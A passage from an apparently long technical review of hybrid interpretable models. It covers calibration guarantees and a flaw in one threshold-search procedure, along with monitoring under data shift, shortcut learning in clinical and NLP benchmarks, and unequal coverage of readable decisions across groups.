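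| 0 | 43% | 5.3 | 1 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 2.1 | 14 | 24% | 15% |
| 1.0 | 74% | 1.4 | 23 | 45% | 14% |
| 2.0 | 82% | 0.9 | 28 | 66% | 12% |

Coverage at zero tolerance was almost nil because any extra error on an input counts as a violation, however small, and with numeric predictions one of the two models is nearly always slightly closer to the true value. Rule-based hybrids reached far higher free coverage because that standard lets gains and losses in accuracy cancel out across the region.

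The gate contributed little to the 66% coverage at the loosest tolerance. Its median AUC was 0.59, not far above chance. Since 82% of inputs were safe, sending every input to the tree would have met the 20% cap on average. Coverage was about 83% on the 28 datasets where the method routed anything and zero on the other seven. In these experiments, the method mostly identified datasets where the tree is good enough nearly everywhere, and less often the part of a mixed dataset where it is good enough.

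Uddin and colleagues also tested 22 ordinary datasets, covering topics such as house prices, air quality and bike rentals. The gate was even weaker on these, with an AUC of about 0.52, yet coverage reached 56% at the loosest tolerance. They applied the same six tolerances to every dataset and don't mention rescaling the targets. These averages are hard to interpret because an error of two units may be trivial for one target and large for another.

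A more obvious approach did much worse. Uddin and colleagues trained a model to predict the degradation itself, added a standard safety margin, and used the simple model wherever the sum was below the tolerance. The violation rate was supposed to stay under 20%, but it exceeded that cap in 56% of cases, and in 72% with a more flexible predictor. The margin is valid on average over all inputs, but routing selects the inputs with the lowest predicted degradation, including many where the prediction is too low.

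The gate's own record was better, although with strict caps it missed the target more often than the promised 10%:

| Cap on violations | Cases where the measured rate exceeded it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 30% | 7% |
| 20% | 12% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 5% | 36% |

### Does searching for a threshold need a correction?

A Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. Uddin and colleagues try every score in the calibration set as a threshold, which makes it more likely that at least one produces a low count by chance. They argue that no correction is necessary because they test the thresholds in a fixed order, and they cite the principle of fixed-sequence testing.

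That principle has a condition that their algorithm doesn't meet. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) states the principle for this kind of problem. One can test a series of settings in a fixed order, each at the full level $\delta$, provided that one stops at the first failure and certifies only the settings that passed before it. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives a short proof. The procedure can certify an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe setting in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This bound holds however many unsafe settings come later.

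Uddin and colleagues' algorithm starts with the lowest threshold, which sends everything to the simple model, and tests each threshold in turn until one passes. The proof no longer applies, because each unsafe threshold tested adds another chance that an unsafe one passes.

As an extreme case, suppose the gate's scores are pure noise and the true violation rate is just above 5% at every threshold. With a cap of 5% and $\delta = 10\%$, a valid method would route nothing at least 90% of the time. With 300 calibration cases, a threshold that routes 45 of them passes if it has no violations, one that routes 77 passes with up to one violation, and so on. The last column gives only the chance that no smaller set has already passed.

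| Routed cases needed | Violations allowed | Added chance of a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 9.9% |
| 77 | 1 | 4.6% |
| 105 | 2 | 3.1% |
| 132 | 3 | 2.3% |
| 158 to 282, in six further steps | 4 to 9 | 7.4% |
| Total | | 27.3% |

The algorithm would therefore approve an unsafe gate 27% of the time, not 10%, and more calibration data would raise the figure by adding thresholds to try. This example is close to the worst possible for 300 calibration cases. If most thresholds are clearly safe or clearly unsafe, few of them can pass by luck and the error is smaller. But the proof has to cover every case, so the claim that it holds for any gate and any data is wrong.

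In their follow-up, Uddin and Bauer keep the same search but add that it relies on the violation rate never rising as the threshold gets stricter. They found that this nearly always held in their data. The condition doesn't repair the guarantee, because the noisy gate also satisfies it by having the same violation rate at every threshold.

### What the missed targets show

This flaw could explain why 36% of cases exceeded the 5% cap, but so could two other things.

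Noise in the test set can make a gate appear to break a guarantee that it kept. Uddin and colleagues can measure the violation rate only on a few hundred test cases at most, so it may differ from the true rate. Suppose a gate's true rate is 4%, under a 5% cap, and it routes 100 test cases. It will show six or more violations, and so exceed the cap, 21% of the time.

The other is which cases are counted. The guarantee limits how often the method approves a gate that breaks the cap, as a share of all uses of the method. The table above leaves out every case where the method routed nothing. With a 10% cap, 7 of the 34 cases with some routing exceeded it, which is 21% of those cases but only 3% of all 210 combinations of dataset and tolerance. With the noisy gate, even a valid procedure would approve something up to 10% of the time, and every one of those approvals would be a mistake.

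The published figures can't separate these three causes. On the 22 ordinary datasets, none of the 35 cases with some routing exceeded a 10% cap, so the flaw in the search may do little harm in many applications. Still, users of a gate are in the position the table describes. They have a gate that passed and want to know how often such gates fail, and no procedure of this kind bounds that rate directly.

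### Searches that keep the guarantee

The simplest repair is to reverse the order: test thresholds from strictest to loosest, stop at the first failure, and use the last threshold that passed. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes this rule for classifiers that may decline to answer, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes it for language models that grade other models' answers.

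If the rule is applied literally, the search starts at the strictest threshold, which routes a single calibration case, too few to certify anything. Syed and Yasaei found that a search in this order stopped at its first step in 15 of 18 runs, because the strictest setting silenced no alarms and the bound was therefore 100%. The remedy is to fix a short list of thresholds before looking at the calibration labels, starting with one that should route enough cases to pass.

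Here is an invented example with five thresholds, a 5% cap and $\delta = 10\%$:

| Routed cases | Violations | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.8% | pass |
| 150 | 3 | 4.4% | pass |
| 200 | 5 | 4.6% | pass |
| 250 | 9 | 5.6% | fail, so stop |
| 300 | 9 | 4.7% | not tested |

The valid procedure sends the top 200 cases to the simple model. Uddin and colleagues' algorithm would start at the bottom of the table, pass the first test there, and send all 300. That might well be the better choice here, but the 10% guarantee wouldn't cover it.

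Learn then Test, the general framework of Angelopoulos and colleagues, also works when the candidates have no natural order. Its simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With five thresholds, each test would have to pass at 2% instead of 10%, and all five in the table would fail. A compromise is to start the ordered search at several points and divide $\delta$ among them, as *I-CALM* (2026) does to decide when a language model should answer.

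The correction requires more evidence as the number of candidates grows. Syed and Yasaei used a grid of 885 combinations of two thresholds. At 95% confidence and a 5% cap, a single candidate needs 59 silenced alarms, none of them real. With 885 candidates, each needs 191. When they chose a setting on one part of the calibration data and tested it on another, the full grid produced a certified setting in only 1 of 15 runs. Choosing a smaller grid on separate data first raised this to 8 of 15, so trying fewer candidates can increase coverage.

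Leaving out the safety margin altogether is much worse. In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied systems that divide queries among language models and must meet two requirements: a maximum error rate on answered queries and a minimum share of queries answered. They picked the cheapest system that met both requirements on an audit sample, then checked it on new data.

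| How the system was approved | Approved something | Approved systems that failed on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that met both targets in the audit | 92% | 32% |
| One system, chosen on other data, met both targets in the audit | 63% | 21% |
| Learn then Test, with a refined Bonferroni correction | 78% | 0.12% |

In the second row, one in five approved systems failed even though nobody searched on the audit data. This happened because meeting a target exactly in a sample leaves no margin for sampling error. Learn then Test nearly eliminated failures, but the systems it approved cost more to run.

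### How much data a rule list would need

A hybrid whose rules serve as the gate has no threshold to calibrate, but the rules themselves come from a search over training data. Frost and colleagues prove how many examples are enough for a list's mistake rate on new inputs to be close to its rate in training. For a list of $k$ rules from a collection of $|R|$, with coverage of at least $\gamma$, the two rates differ by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$ if

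$$n \geq \frac{16k}{\varepsilon^2\gamma^2} \ln\frac{2|R|}{\delta}.$$

Take five rules from a collection of 300, coverage of 60%, a margin of 2 percentage points and 95% confidence. The bound demands

$$\frac{16 \times 5}{0.02^2 \times 0.6^2} \times \ln\frac{600}{0.05} \approx 5.2 \text{ million examples.}$$

Frost and colleagues' datasets have between 270 and 41,188 examples. With the largest, the same formula gives a margin of about 23 percentage points, so a list that was wrong on 5% of training examples might be wrong on 28% in use. The theorem shows that the problem is learnable in principle, but it can't certify any list in their experiments.

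The number is so large partly because the bound has to hold for every list the search might return, and there are more than two trillion lists of five rules. Testing one finished list on fresh data avoids this. By a standard inequality, about 4,600 covered examples, or 7,700 in total, are then enough for the same 2-point margin. If only an upper limit matters, the Clopper–Pearson method requires even fewer. Someone who wants a guarantee for a rule list should therefore set data aside and test the list on it after the search. They should also record the black box's answers on that data to count violations as well as mistakes.

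### When the data change

All these guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. Suppose the simple model's violation rate is 1% for a bank's existing customers and 9% for new ones. If 80% of the calibration cases are existing customers, the overall rate is 2.6%, which is within a 5% cap. If the bank then advertises and new customers become 60% of applicants, the rate rises to 5.8%, which exceeds the cap even though neither model has changed and each type of customer behaves as before.

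A bank that knows how the mix of customers has changed can correct for the change by weighting each calibration case. *A Gentle Introduction* describes this method for a related kind of guarantee, and Uddin and colleagues suggest extending it to their own. In the example, each existing customer would get a weight of 0.5 and each new one a weight of 3. The estimate then depends heavily on a few cases, so 300 weighted cases give only about as much information as 150 unweighted ones. Weighting can't correct for a change in the relationship between features and outcomes, for example if a recession makes a once reliable sign of repayment meaningless. The bank can detect that kind of change only by collecting new labels.

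*RouteNLP* (2026), which describes a system for dividing queries among language models, therefore recommends using calibrated thresholds only as a starting point and monitoring the system in use. Hu and colleagues also call for monitoring, along with a safe fallback and a new audit when the data shift.

Monitoring a hybrid means continuing to run the black box on a random sample of the inputs that the simple model handles. The sample has to be random because complaints or unusual cases would give a distorted picture. The disagreement rate between the models can be tracked immediately, but each model's error rate can be calculated only once the true outcomes are known, which may take years for a loan.

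Suppose the models normally disagree on 1% of inputs in the region, and the bank wants to notice if this rises to 3%. A sample of 400 inputs is about enough. It would contain four disagreements on average at the normal rate and twelve at the higher rate. If the bank raises an alarm at eight or more, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 91% chance of catching the rise.

Repeating the check brings back the problem of multiple tests. A bank that drew a new sample of 400 every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the alarm level to ten disagreements lowers that to 9%, but the chance of catching a real rise in any one month falls to 76%. If the rise persists, the chance of catching it within two months is still about 94%.

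For yes-or-no predictions, every violation is a disagreement, so the violation rate can't exceed the disagreement rate. If the two models disagree on 3% of inputs, the black box can outperform the simple model on at most 3% of inputs. The bank can therefore monitor replacement, in Uddin and colleagues' sense, without waiting to see whether borrowers repay their loans.

But disagreement can't reveal errors that the models share. If a large local employer closes, both models may go on approving its former workers. The disagreement rate then stays at 1% and the violation rate stays low, while both models' error rates climb. The same happens if both models have learned a shortcut that stops working. Degradation doesn't reveal these errors either, because it compares the simple model with a black box that is failing in the same way. The bank would need the true outcomes of about 1,000 loans to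 notice the simple model's error rate rising from 4% to 6%, with similar chances of a false alarm and a miss.

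## Inputs the complex model only appears to handle well

A shortcut that both models share can also survive every test before anyone uses them, as long as it works in the test data.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features.

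Another method learned readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics often seek care sooner. Without intensive care, their risk is much higher than average, so a hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would withhold the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

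The labels correctly recorded whether each patient had died. But they described outcomes under the care that patients received, and the hospital needed to know what would happen without that care. A larger test set from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant patients, for example, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing the weight.

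### What a hybrid would do with the rule

Suppose a hybrid's test set contains 100 asthmatics, of whom 5 died. The black box and a rule both label all 100 low risk. When scored against actual deaths, both are wrong about the same 5 patients, so their accuracy is equal, fidelity is 100% and the violation rate is zero. Now suppose a doctor changes the rule to label asthmatics high risk. The new rule is wrong about the 95 who survived, and the black box was right about all of them, so the violation rate is 95%. A gate with a statistical guarantee would therefore accept the original rule, which is dangerous, and reject the doctor's safe one.

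A doctor can read the rule and object to it, but if nobody does, the hybrid makes the same mistake as the black box. Just deleting the rule may not help, because asthmatics then go to the black box, which has probably learned the same pattern. The hospital has to put a corrected rule at the top of the list so that no asthmatic reaches the black box.

Retraining without the asthma feature might not work either. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature can change how a retrained model uses the features correlated with it. Their data also included wheezing and chronic lung disease, and a retrained model could learn part of the asthma pattern from those.

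Inspecting a readable model also reveals only the faults in that model. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. They suspect the same cause: earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the 1990s neural network had learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had no rules about either. A hybrid with three short rules would reveal even less about its black box.

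### Permission or warning

Wang treats a simple model's success as a sign that the black box is unnecessary, but researchers who study dataset bias often treat it as a warning. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues argue in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) that a hard problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so when a very simple model does nearly as well as a deep network, the network may have learned a shortcut.

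They demonstrated this with handwritten digits. In one version of the data, colour gave away which digit an image showed. They trained a linear classifier and a deep network on this version and on the plain one:

| Training images | Test images | Linear classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 90.8% | 99.6% |
| Coloured | Coloured | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Coloured | Plain | 61.7% | 38.4% |

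Colour reduced the network's lead from 8.8 points to 2.9, but the third row shows that neither model had learned to recognise digits reliably. Someone who saw only the second row might mistakenly conclude that the linear classifier could replace the network on most inputs with little loss of accuracy.

A small gap between a simple and a complex model is more worrying when simple models rarely succeed for good reasons. Suppose one dataset in ten contains a strong shortcut, and simple models do well on 90% of those. If they also do well on half of the sound datasets, there is a 17% chance that a simple model's success comes from a shortcut. If they do well on only 2% of the sound datasets, the chance is 83%. Tables with noisy outcomes, such as loan repayment, are more like the first case, and recognising objects in photographs is more like the second. The two readings of a small gap conflict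 less than they seem to, because hybrid-model research has mostly used tables, while research on bias has mostly used images and text.

### Sentences that give away the answer

A well-known warning comes from natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. To build the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote one sentence of each kind for each caption. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

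Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair. The task is to judge how the second sentence relates to the first, so the classifier should have been unable to do it, but it was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it was right 52–54% of the time. The workers who wrote the second sentences had habits that gave away the label. Words such as "nobody" and "never" suggested a contradiction, and so did "cat", probably because many of the first sentences described photographs of dogs. Sentences that neither followed from the first nor contradicted it tended to be longer.

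They then divided the SNLI test questions into easy ones, which this classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models, given both sentences, scored 93.4% on the easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. Hard questions may also be more ambiguous, so the drop doesn't prove how much the model relied on the clues. But a hybrid method would tend to use the clues, because a rule that answers "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains "nobody" could match the black box on many test questions without using the first sentence.

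Success on an easy question can still be legitimate. Gururangan and colleagues note that "animal" often appears in sentences that follow from the caption, which is reasonable because a dog is an animal. They also warn that deleting easy questions can create new clues. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign that the label is one of the other two.

### Weak models as detectors

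If weak models mostly learn shortcuts, their successes can show which training examples to distrust. Dagaev and colleagues tested this on all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10. In one version, they added a short line to the corner of 30% of the training images, red for one class and blue for the other. They trained a very small network first and gave each image the weight

$$w_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

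where $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the small network gives to the correct class. An image that it classifies with 98% confidence has a weight of 0.02, while one at 55% has a weight of 0.45. A large network then trained on the weighted images.

Weights from the small network separated marked from unmarked images with 91.5% accuracy. Weights from a large network reached only 70.0%, the same as calling every image unmarked. After weighted training, the large network was about equally accurate whether the marks were correct, missing or swapped between the classes. The method helped less on easy pairs such as frogs and ships, probably because even the small network could learn real differences between them. Dagaev and colleagues acknowledge that no simple procedure guarantees a detector weak enough to learn only shortcuts.

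In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used TinyBERT, a language model with 4 million parameters, to detect shortcuts in MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. TinyBERT was 67% accurate, compared with 84% for BERT, which has 110 million parameters. They manually sorted 1,000 of TinyBERT's most confident mistakes on training examples. In 43% of these, the second sentence contained a negation and TinyBERT predicted a contradiction. In another 43%, the two sentences shared at least five words and TinyBERT predicted that the second followed from the first.

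A separate test, HANS, contains pairs of sentences that share many words. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" share all their words, but neither follows from the other. On pairs where the second sentence didn't follow from the first, TinyBERT was right 0.4% of the time and BERT 26.7%. BERT had a considerable lead on ordinary questions, but in most of these cases it still followed the same shortcut as TinyBERT, treating shared words as a sign that the second sentence followed.

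Sanh and colleagues retrained BERT with a method known as a product of experts. During training, it adds TinyBERT's score for each answer, $w$, to BERT's score, $m$. For a yes-or-no question, an example changes the main model's score for the correct answer in proportion to

$$1 - \sigma(m + w),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Rasch model. If the main model is undecided, so that $m = 0$, this is 0.05 when the weak model gives the correct answer 95% and 0.95 when it gives it 5%. The main model therefore learns 19 times as much from the weak model's confident mistake as from its confident success.

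This raised BERT's accuracy on the difficult HANS pairs from 26.7% to 56.4%. But it lowered accuracy from 98.1% to 81.1% on the pairs where the second sentence did follow, and from 84.5% to 81.4% on ordinary questions. Over both halves of HANS, accuracy rose only from 62% to 69%, so much of the improvement came from answering "follows" less often. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that the method raised accuracy on SNLI itself by just 0.2 points.

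### Shortcuts in tests of current models

Newer benchmarks have similar weaknesses. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question:

| Benchmark | Accuracy from the options alone | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
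| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |
| GoldenSwag | 93% | 25% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |

The best small language model's score of 80.4% on MMLU-Pro, discussed earlier, could overstate how often a small model can replace a large one in practice. Some of the questions may contain clues in their options, and real users don't supply options. However, Chandak and colleagues point out that a model that sees the whole question needn't use the clues.

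Questions about images have the same problem. In *MMGist* (2026), five recent models answered 66.7% of the questions about the diagrams in one benchmark without seeing the diagrams. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and found that four leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. That ratio somewhat overstates the problem, because guessing also scores points. With four options per question, random guessing would score 25%, which is 31% of an 80% score.

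After training on the public questions of ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters outscored every leading multimodal model in the comparison on held-out questions. It also outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Judged by accuracy alone, this model could replace the larger ones on the whole benchmark (100% free coverage), even though it answers without the X-rays.

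### When answering from part of the input is reasonable

Succeeding with only part of the input isn't always a fault. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the answer options and then analysed the reasoning that some of them wrote. Some relied on superficial clues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false options or worked out what the question must have been. On a test of school science, when models tried to infer the question, their guess matched the real one 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9% of the time if they answered incorrectly. Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it only as soft evidence.

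Whether a pattern counts as a shortcut also depends on what the model is for. VSI-Bench tests whether models understand the space shown in a video, and some of its questions ask how large an object is. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that the average size for each kind of object was by far the most useful clue on these questions, because objects such as dishwashers barely vary in size. Answering with the average defeats the purpose of a vision test, but it would work well for someone who wants to know whether a dishwasher will fit in a kitchen. Other patterns in VSI-Bench are useless elsewhere, such as the fact that more than half of its counting questions have the answer 2.

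Brown and colleagues separate these cases by measuring how much a text-only model improves after training on other questions from the same test. On VSI-Bench it gained 17.9 points, so the test contained many patterns that could be learned from text alone. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, it gained nothing, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. They conclude that GPT-4o mostly relied on general knowledge there. Such knowledge is more likely than patterns specific to one test to help on questions from another source.

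### Checks beyond the test set

Doctors caught the asthma rule because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Expert review works less well when a pattern has several plausible explanations. In the additive model of Caruana and colleagues, the risk of death jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Retirement might explain the first jump, and doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but the second jump could also be an accident of the sample. An expert who can think of a reason for each jump may approve both.

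Data from another source can expose a shortcut if the new data lacks it, as plain digits did for the models that relied on colour. But a new source may have the same shortcut. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could still predict language inference labels from the second sentence alone when language models had written the data. Similarly, data from a second hospital wouldn't expose the asthma pattern if that hospital also sent asthmatics to intensive care. To learn what happens to asthmatics without intensive care, a hospital would have to withhold it from some of them, which Caruana and colleagues say is usually unethical.

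Researchers can also alter an input and see whether the answer changes as it should. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about X-rays, such as whether a certain abnormality was present. They then replaced the X-ray with another patient's. When the new patient had the same correct answer, a right answer should have stayed the same. When the correct answer was the opposite, it should have changed. These are six of the systems:

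| System | Accuracy | Right answers that changed when the correct answer stayed the same | Right answers that changed when the correct answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 26% | 48% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 24% | 54% |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 14% | 15% |

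The text-only model is more accurate than two systems that receive the X-ray, though the accuracy figures cover a wider set of questions than the swaps. Those two do badly because, as the swaps show, LLaVA-Med-7B answers "yes" to everything and Mistral's answers change about equally often whether or not the correct answer does. The first three systems do use the image, but each still gives about half of its originally right answers after a swap has made them wrong.

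The same technique can repair a test question. Balepur and colleagues describe one about heat-producing reactions whose options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, a model chose the correct answer, the engine, because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the answer this way.

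Altering inputs reveals an error only if someone knows how the answer should change. If a doctor changed "asthma" from no to yes in a patient's record, both the rule and the network would lower the predicted risk. This would show that both use asthma, but the doctor would need medical knowledge to recognize that they use it in the wrong direction.

### A rule about June

Reviewers also need to know how the data was collected. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) found that, in two parts of a benchmark of questions about images, the text of a question was enough to separate answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly. The benchmark's builders had created the unanswerable questions by removing options or filling in standard templates, which left recognisable wording.

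Wang's crowdfunding model may have a similar problem. It was 77% accurate when its rules covered 82% of appeals and its neural network handled the rest. If the network was as accurate on the remaining 18% as it was overall (96%), the rules were right about 73% of the time. One rule predicts failure for every appeal launched in June.

The data cover October 2016 to June 2018, and Wang defines failure as raising less than 10% of the target. Appeals can run for several weeks, but if the company counted donations when the data ended, one launched on 20 June 2018 would have had only about ten days to reach 10%. The rule may therefore reflect when the company stopped counting, rather than June being a bad month to ask for money. This is an inference, since Wang doesn't report when the company took the final totals.

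The data also include June 2017, so the two explanations can be tested. If June is a bad month, June appeals should fail unusually often in both years. If the cut-off is responsible, the excess failures should occur only in 2018, mostly in late June, with some in late May. Counting donations over the same number of days for every appeal would remove the problem.

Another rule predicts failure for appeals launched before the 18th of any month. As printed, it covers more than half of all launch dates and makes redundant a narrower rule about the first five days, so it may be a misprint. If it is correct, it needs explaining as much as the June rule does.

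The network could also have learned from the cut-off, because it received the features known at launch. For appeals from the last days of June 2018, the week of daily activity it received might also have been incomplete. Its 96% accuracy could therefore be partly due to the cut-off. The network could at least use other evidence, whereas the June rule would label every appeal from the following June a failure, however well the appeal was doing. Wang's method checks such positive rules first, so neither the other rules nor the network could change that label.

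### Simplified models on new kinds of input

Even if a complex model has learned something sound, a simple model that matches it on familiar data may not match it elsewhere. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on small transformers that predicted which type of bracket should close a string such as "( [ ] { }". The strings had 20 types of bracket, and the training strings were nested at most 10 deep.

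A transformer finds the matching bracket by comparing lists of numbers that represent each position in the string. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step by keeping only the few directions in which the numbers varied most across 1,000 training strings. With four directions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of new strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. A version with eight directions failed on some strings with brackets nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly.

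The analysis suggests that the simplified versions kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions. The coarse information was usually enough for familiar strings, so the loss didn't show up on those strings.

Another simplification, which put all of the model's attention on the highest-scoring earlier position, had the opposite effect. The original could divide its attention among several positions. The simplified version matched the original on every test except strings with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Attending only to the best match suits a task with exactly one matching bracket.

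Similar gaps appear in larger transformers trained on Java code. When predicting names that had appeared earlier in the code, a network with one part simplified agreed with the original 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on other programming languages. Deeper nesting within Java made no noticeable difference, so the gap depended on how the new inputs differed from the old ones.

Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified one component at a time. The simplified versions were still neural networks, so the results are only indirect evidence about rule lists. But a rule search also keeps the patterns that account for most of the training data, and it can drop a pattern that matters mainly on unfamiliar inputs.

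### Either model can be the safer one

Replacing a black box can therefore make a system better or worse on new kinds of input. In the first two rows below, researchers tested models on data where a shortcut from training no longer worked. In a third experiment, Dagaev and colleagues trained models on photographs from 200 classes, giving each class its own artistic style, then tested the models on ordinary photographs.

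| Training data and new test | Familiar data: simple model | Familiar data: complex model | New data: simple model | New data: complex model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, then plain ones | 97.0% | 99.9% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| Sentence pairs, then misleading pairs | 66.9% | 84.5% | 0.4% | 26.7% |
| Stylised photographs, then ordinary ones | 70.1% | 88.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The complex model did better on familiar data every time. On new data, the simple model did better on digits, the complex model did better on sentences, and both performed at about chance on photographs. No one could have used the results on familiar data to predict these differences.

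Replacing a complex model with a simple rule can remove a fault if the rule doesn't use the feature behind the model's shortcut. Dagaev and colleagues mention a real system that predicted pneumonia partly from a metal token visible in the X-rays. Suppose such a system is 95% accurate at the hospital that supplied its data, and a rule based on temperature and breathing rate is 88% accurate there. At a hospital without the tokens, the system's accuracy falls to 75% and the rule's stays at 88%. Replacing the system would gain 13 points at the second hospital, but a gate trained at the first would keep sending patients to the system, because the replacement loses 7 points there.

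Replacing a network with a simple rule can also remove sound behaviour. Suppose the network has learned that a high temperature is more dangerous for patients who take a certain drug, but few patients in the data take it. A rule that ignores the drug could match the network's overall accuracy and do noticeably worse only at a hospital where the drug is common. Monitoring would eventually show the two models disagreeing more often, but not which was right. Someone choosing between them should therefore test both on altered inputs or data from another source, even in regions where they perform equally well on the ordinary test set.

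## Who is given the simple model and who is harmed by it

Because a violation rate is an average, it can look good while a small group does badly. Suppose a bank sends 10,000 applicants to a simple model with a 5% cap on violations:

| Applicants | Number | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Everyone else | 9,600 | 300 | 3.1% |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

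The bank has met its cap, and a guarantee on the overall rate would still hold. A 5% cap does not limit violations in any group that makes up 5% or less of these applicants, because every member could suffer a violation without the overall rate exceeding 5%.

Checking groups one by one takes much more data. The bank would need at least 45 self-employed applicants to certify a 5% cap for them, and finding that many would take about 1,125 routed cases. Combining attributes also increases the number of groups to check. Three age bands, two sexes and three racial categories make 18 combinations, and *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) notes that many such groups are too small for reliable estimates. Some researchers therefore weight each group's disparity by its size. In the example, the self-employed are 45 points above the average, but a 4% weight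 reduces that to 1.8 points, which is easy to overlook.

Starting from the violations is more efficient. The self-employed make up 4% of the routed applicants but account for 40% of the violations, so a sample of 50 violations would include about 20 of theirs. This only works if the bank has recorded who is self-employed.

### Unequal access to readable decisions

People outside the region may get more accurate decisions, but they don't get readable ones. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* measures how evenly hybrids share out readable decisions. For a group $p$ with members $S_p$, its coverage is the share of members who fall in the region, and the disparity is the gap between the best- and worst-covered groups:

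$$\text{IC}_p = \frac{|\Omega \cap S_p|}{|S_p|}, \qquad \text{ICD} = \max_p \text{IC}_p - \min_p \text{IC}_p.$$

One hybrid for COMPAS, which Ferry and colleagues trained, shows how a gap can arise:

1. No prior crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend.
2. More than five prior crimes and aged 24 to 30: will reoffend.
3. One to three prior crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend.
4. Everyone else: random forest.

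Nobody under 24 can get a readable decision. People in their late twenties can get one only if it is unfavourable, and people over 30 only if it is favourable.

The study used four methods (Hybrid Rule Sets, companion rule lists and both versions of HybridCORELS) on COMPAS, Adult and ACS Employment, with groups defined by age, gender and race. For each of ten settings per method, the researchers trained one hybrid on the original training data and 1,000 more on random resamples of it. They sorted the hybrids into four bands of coverage, removed duplicates, and kept those with nearly the same training accuracy as the reference model for their band.

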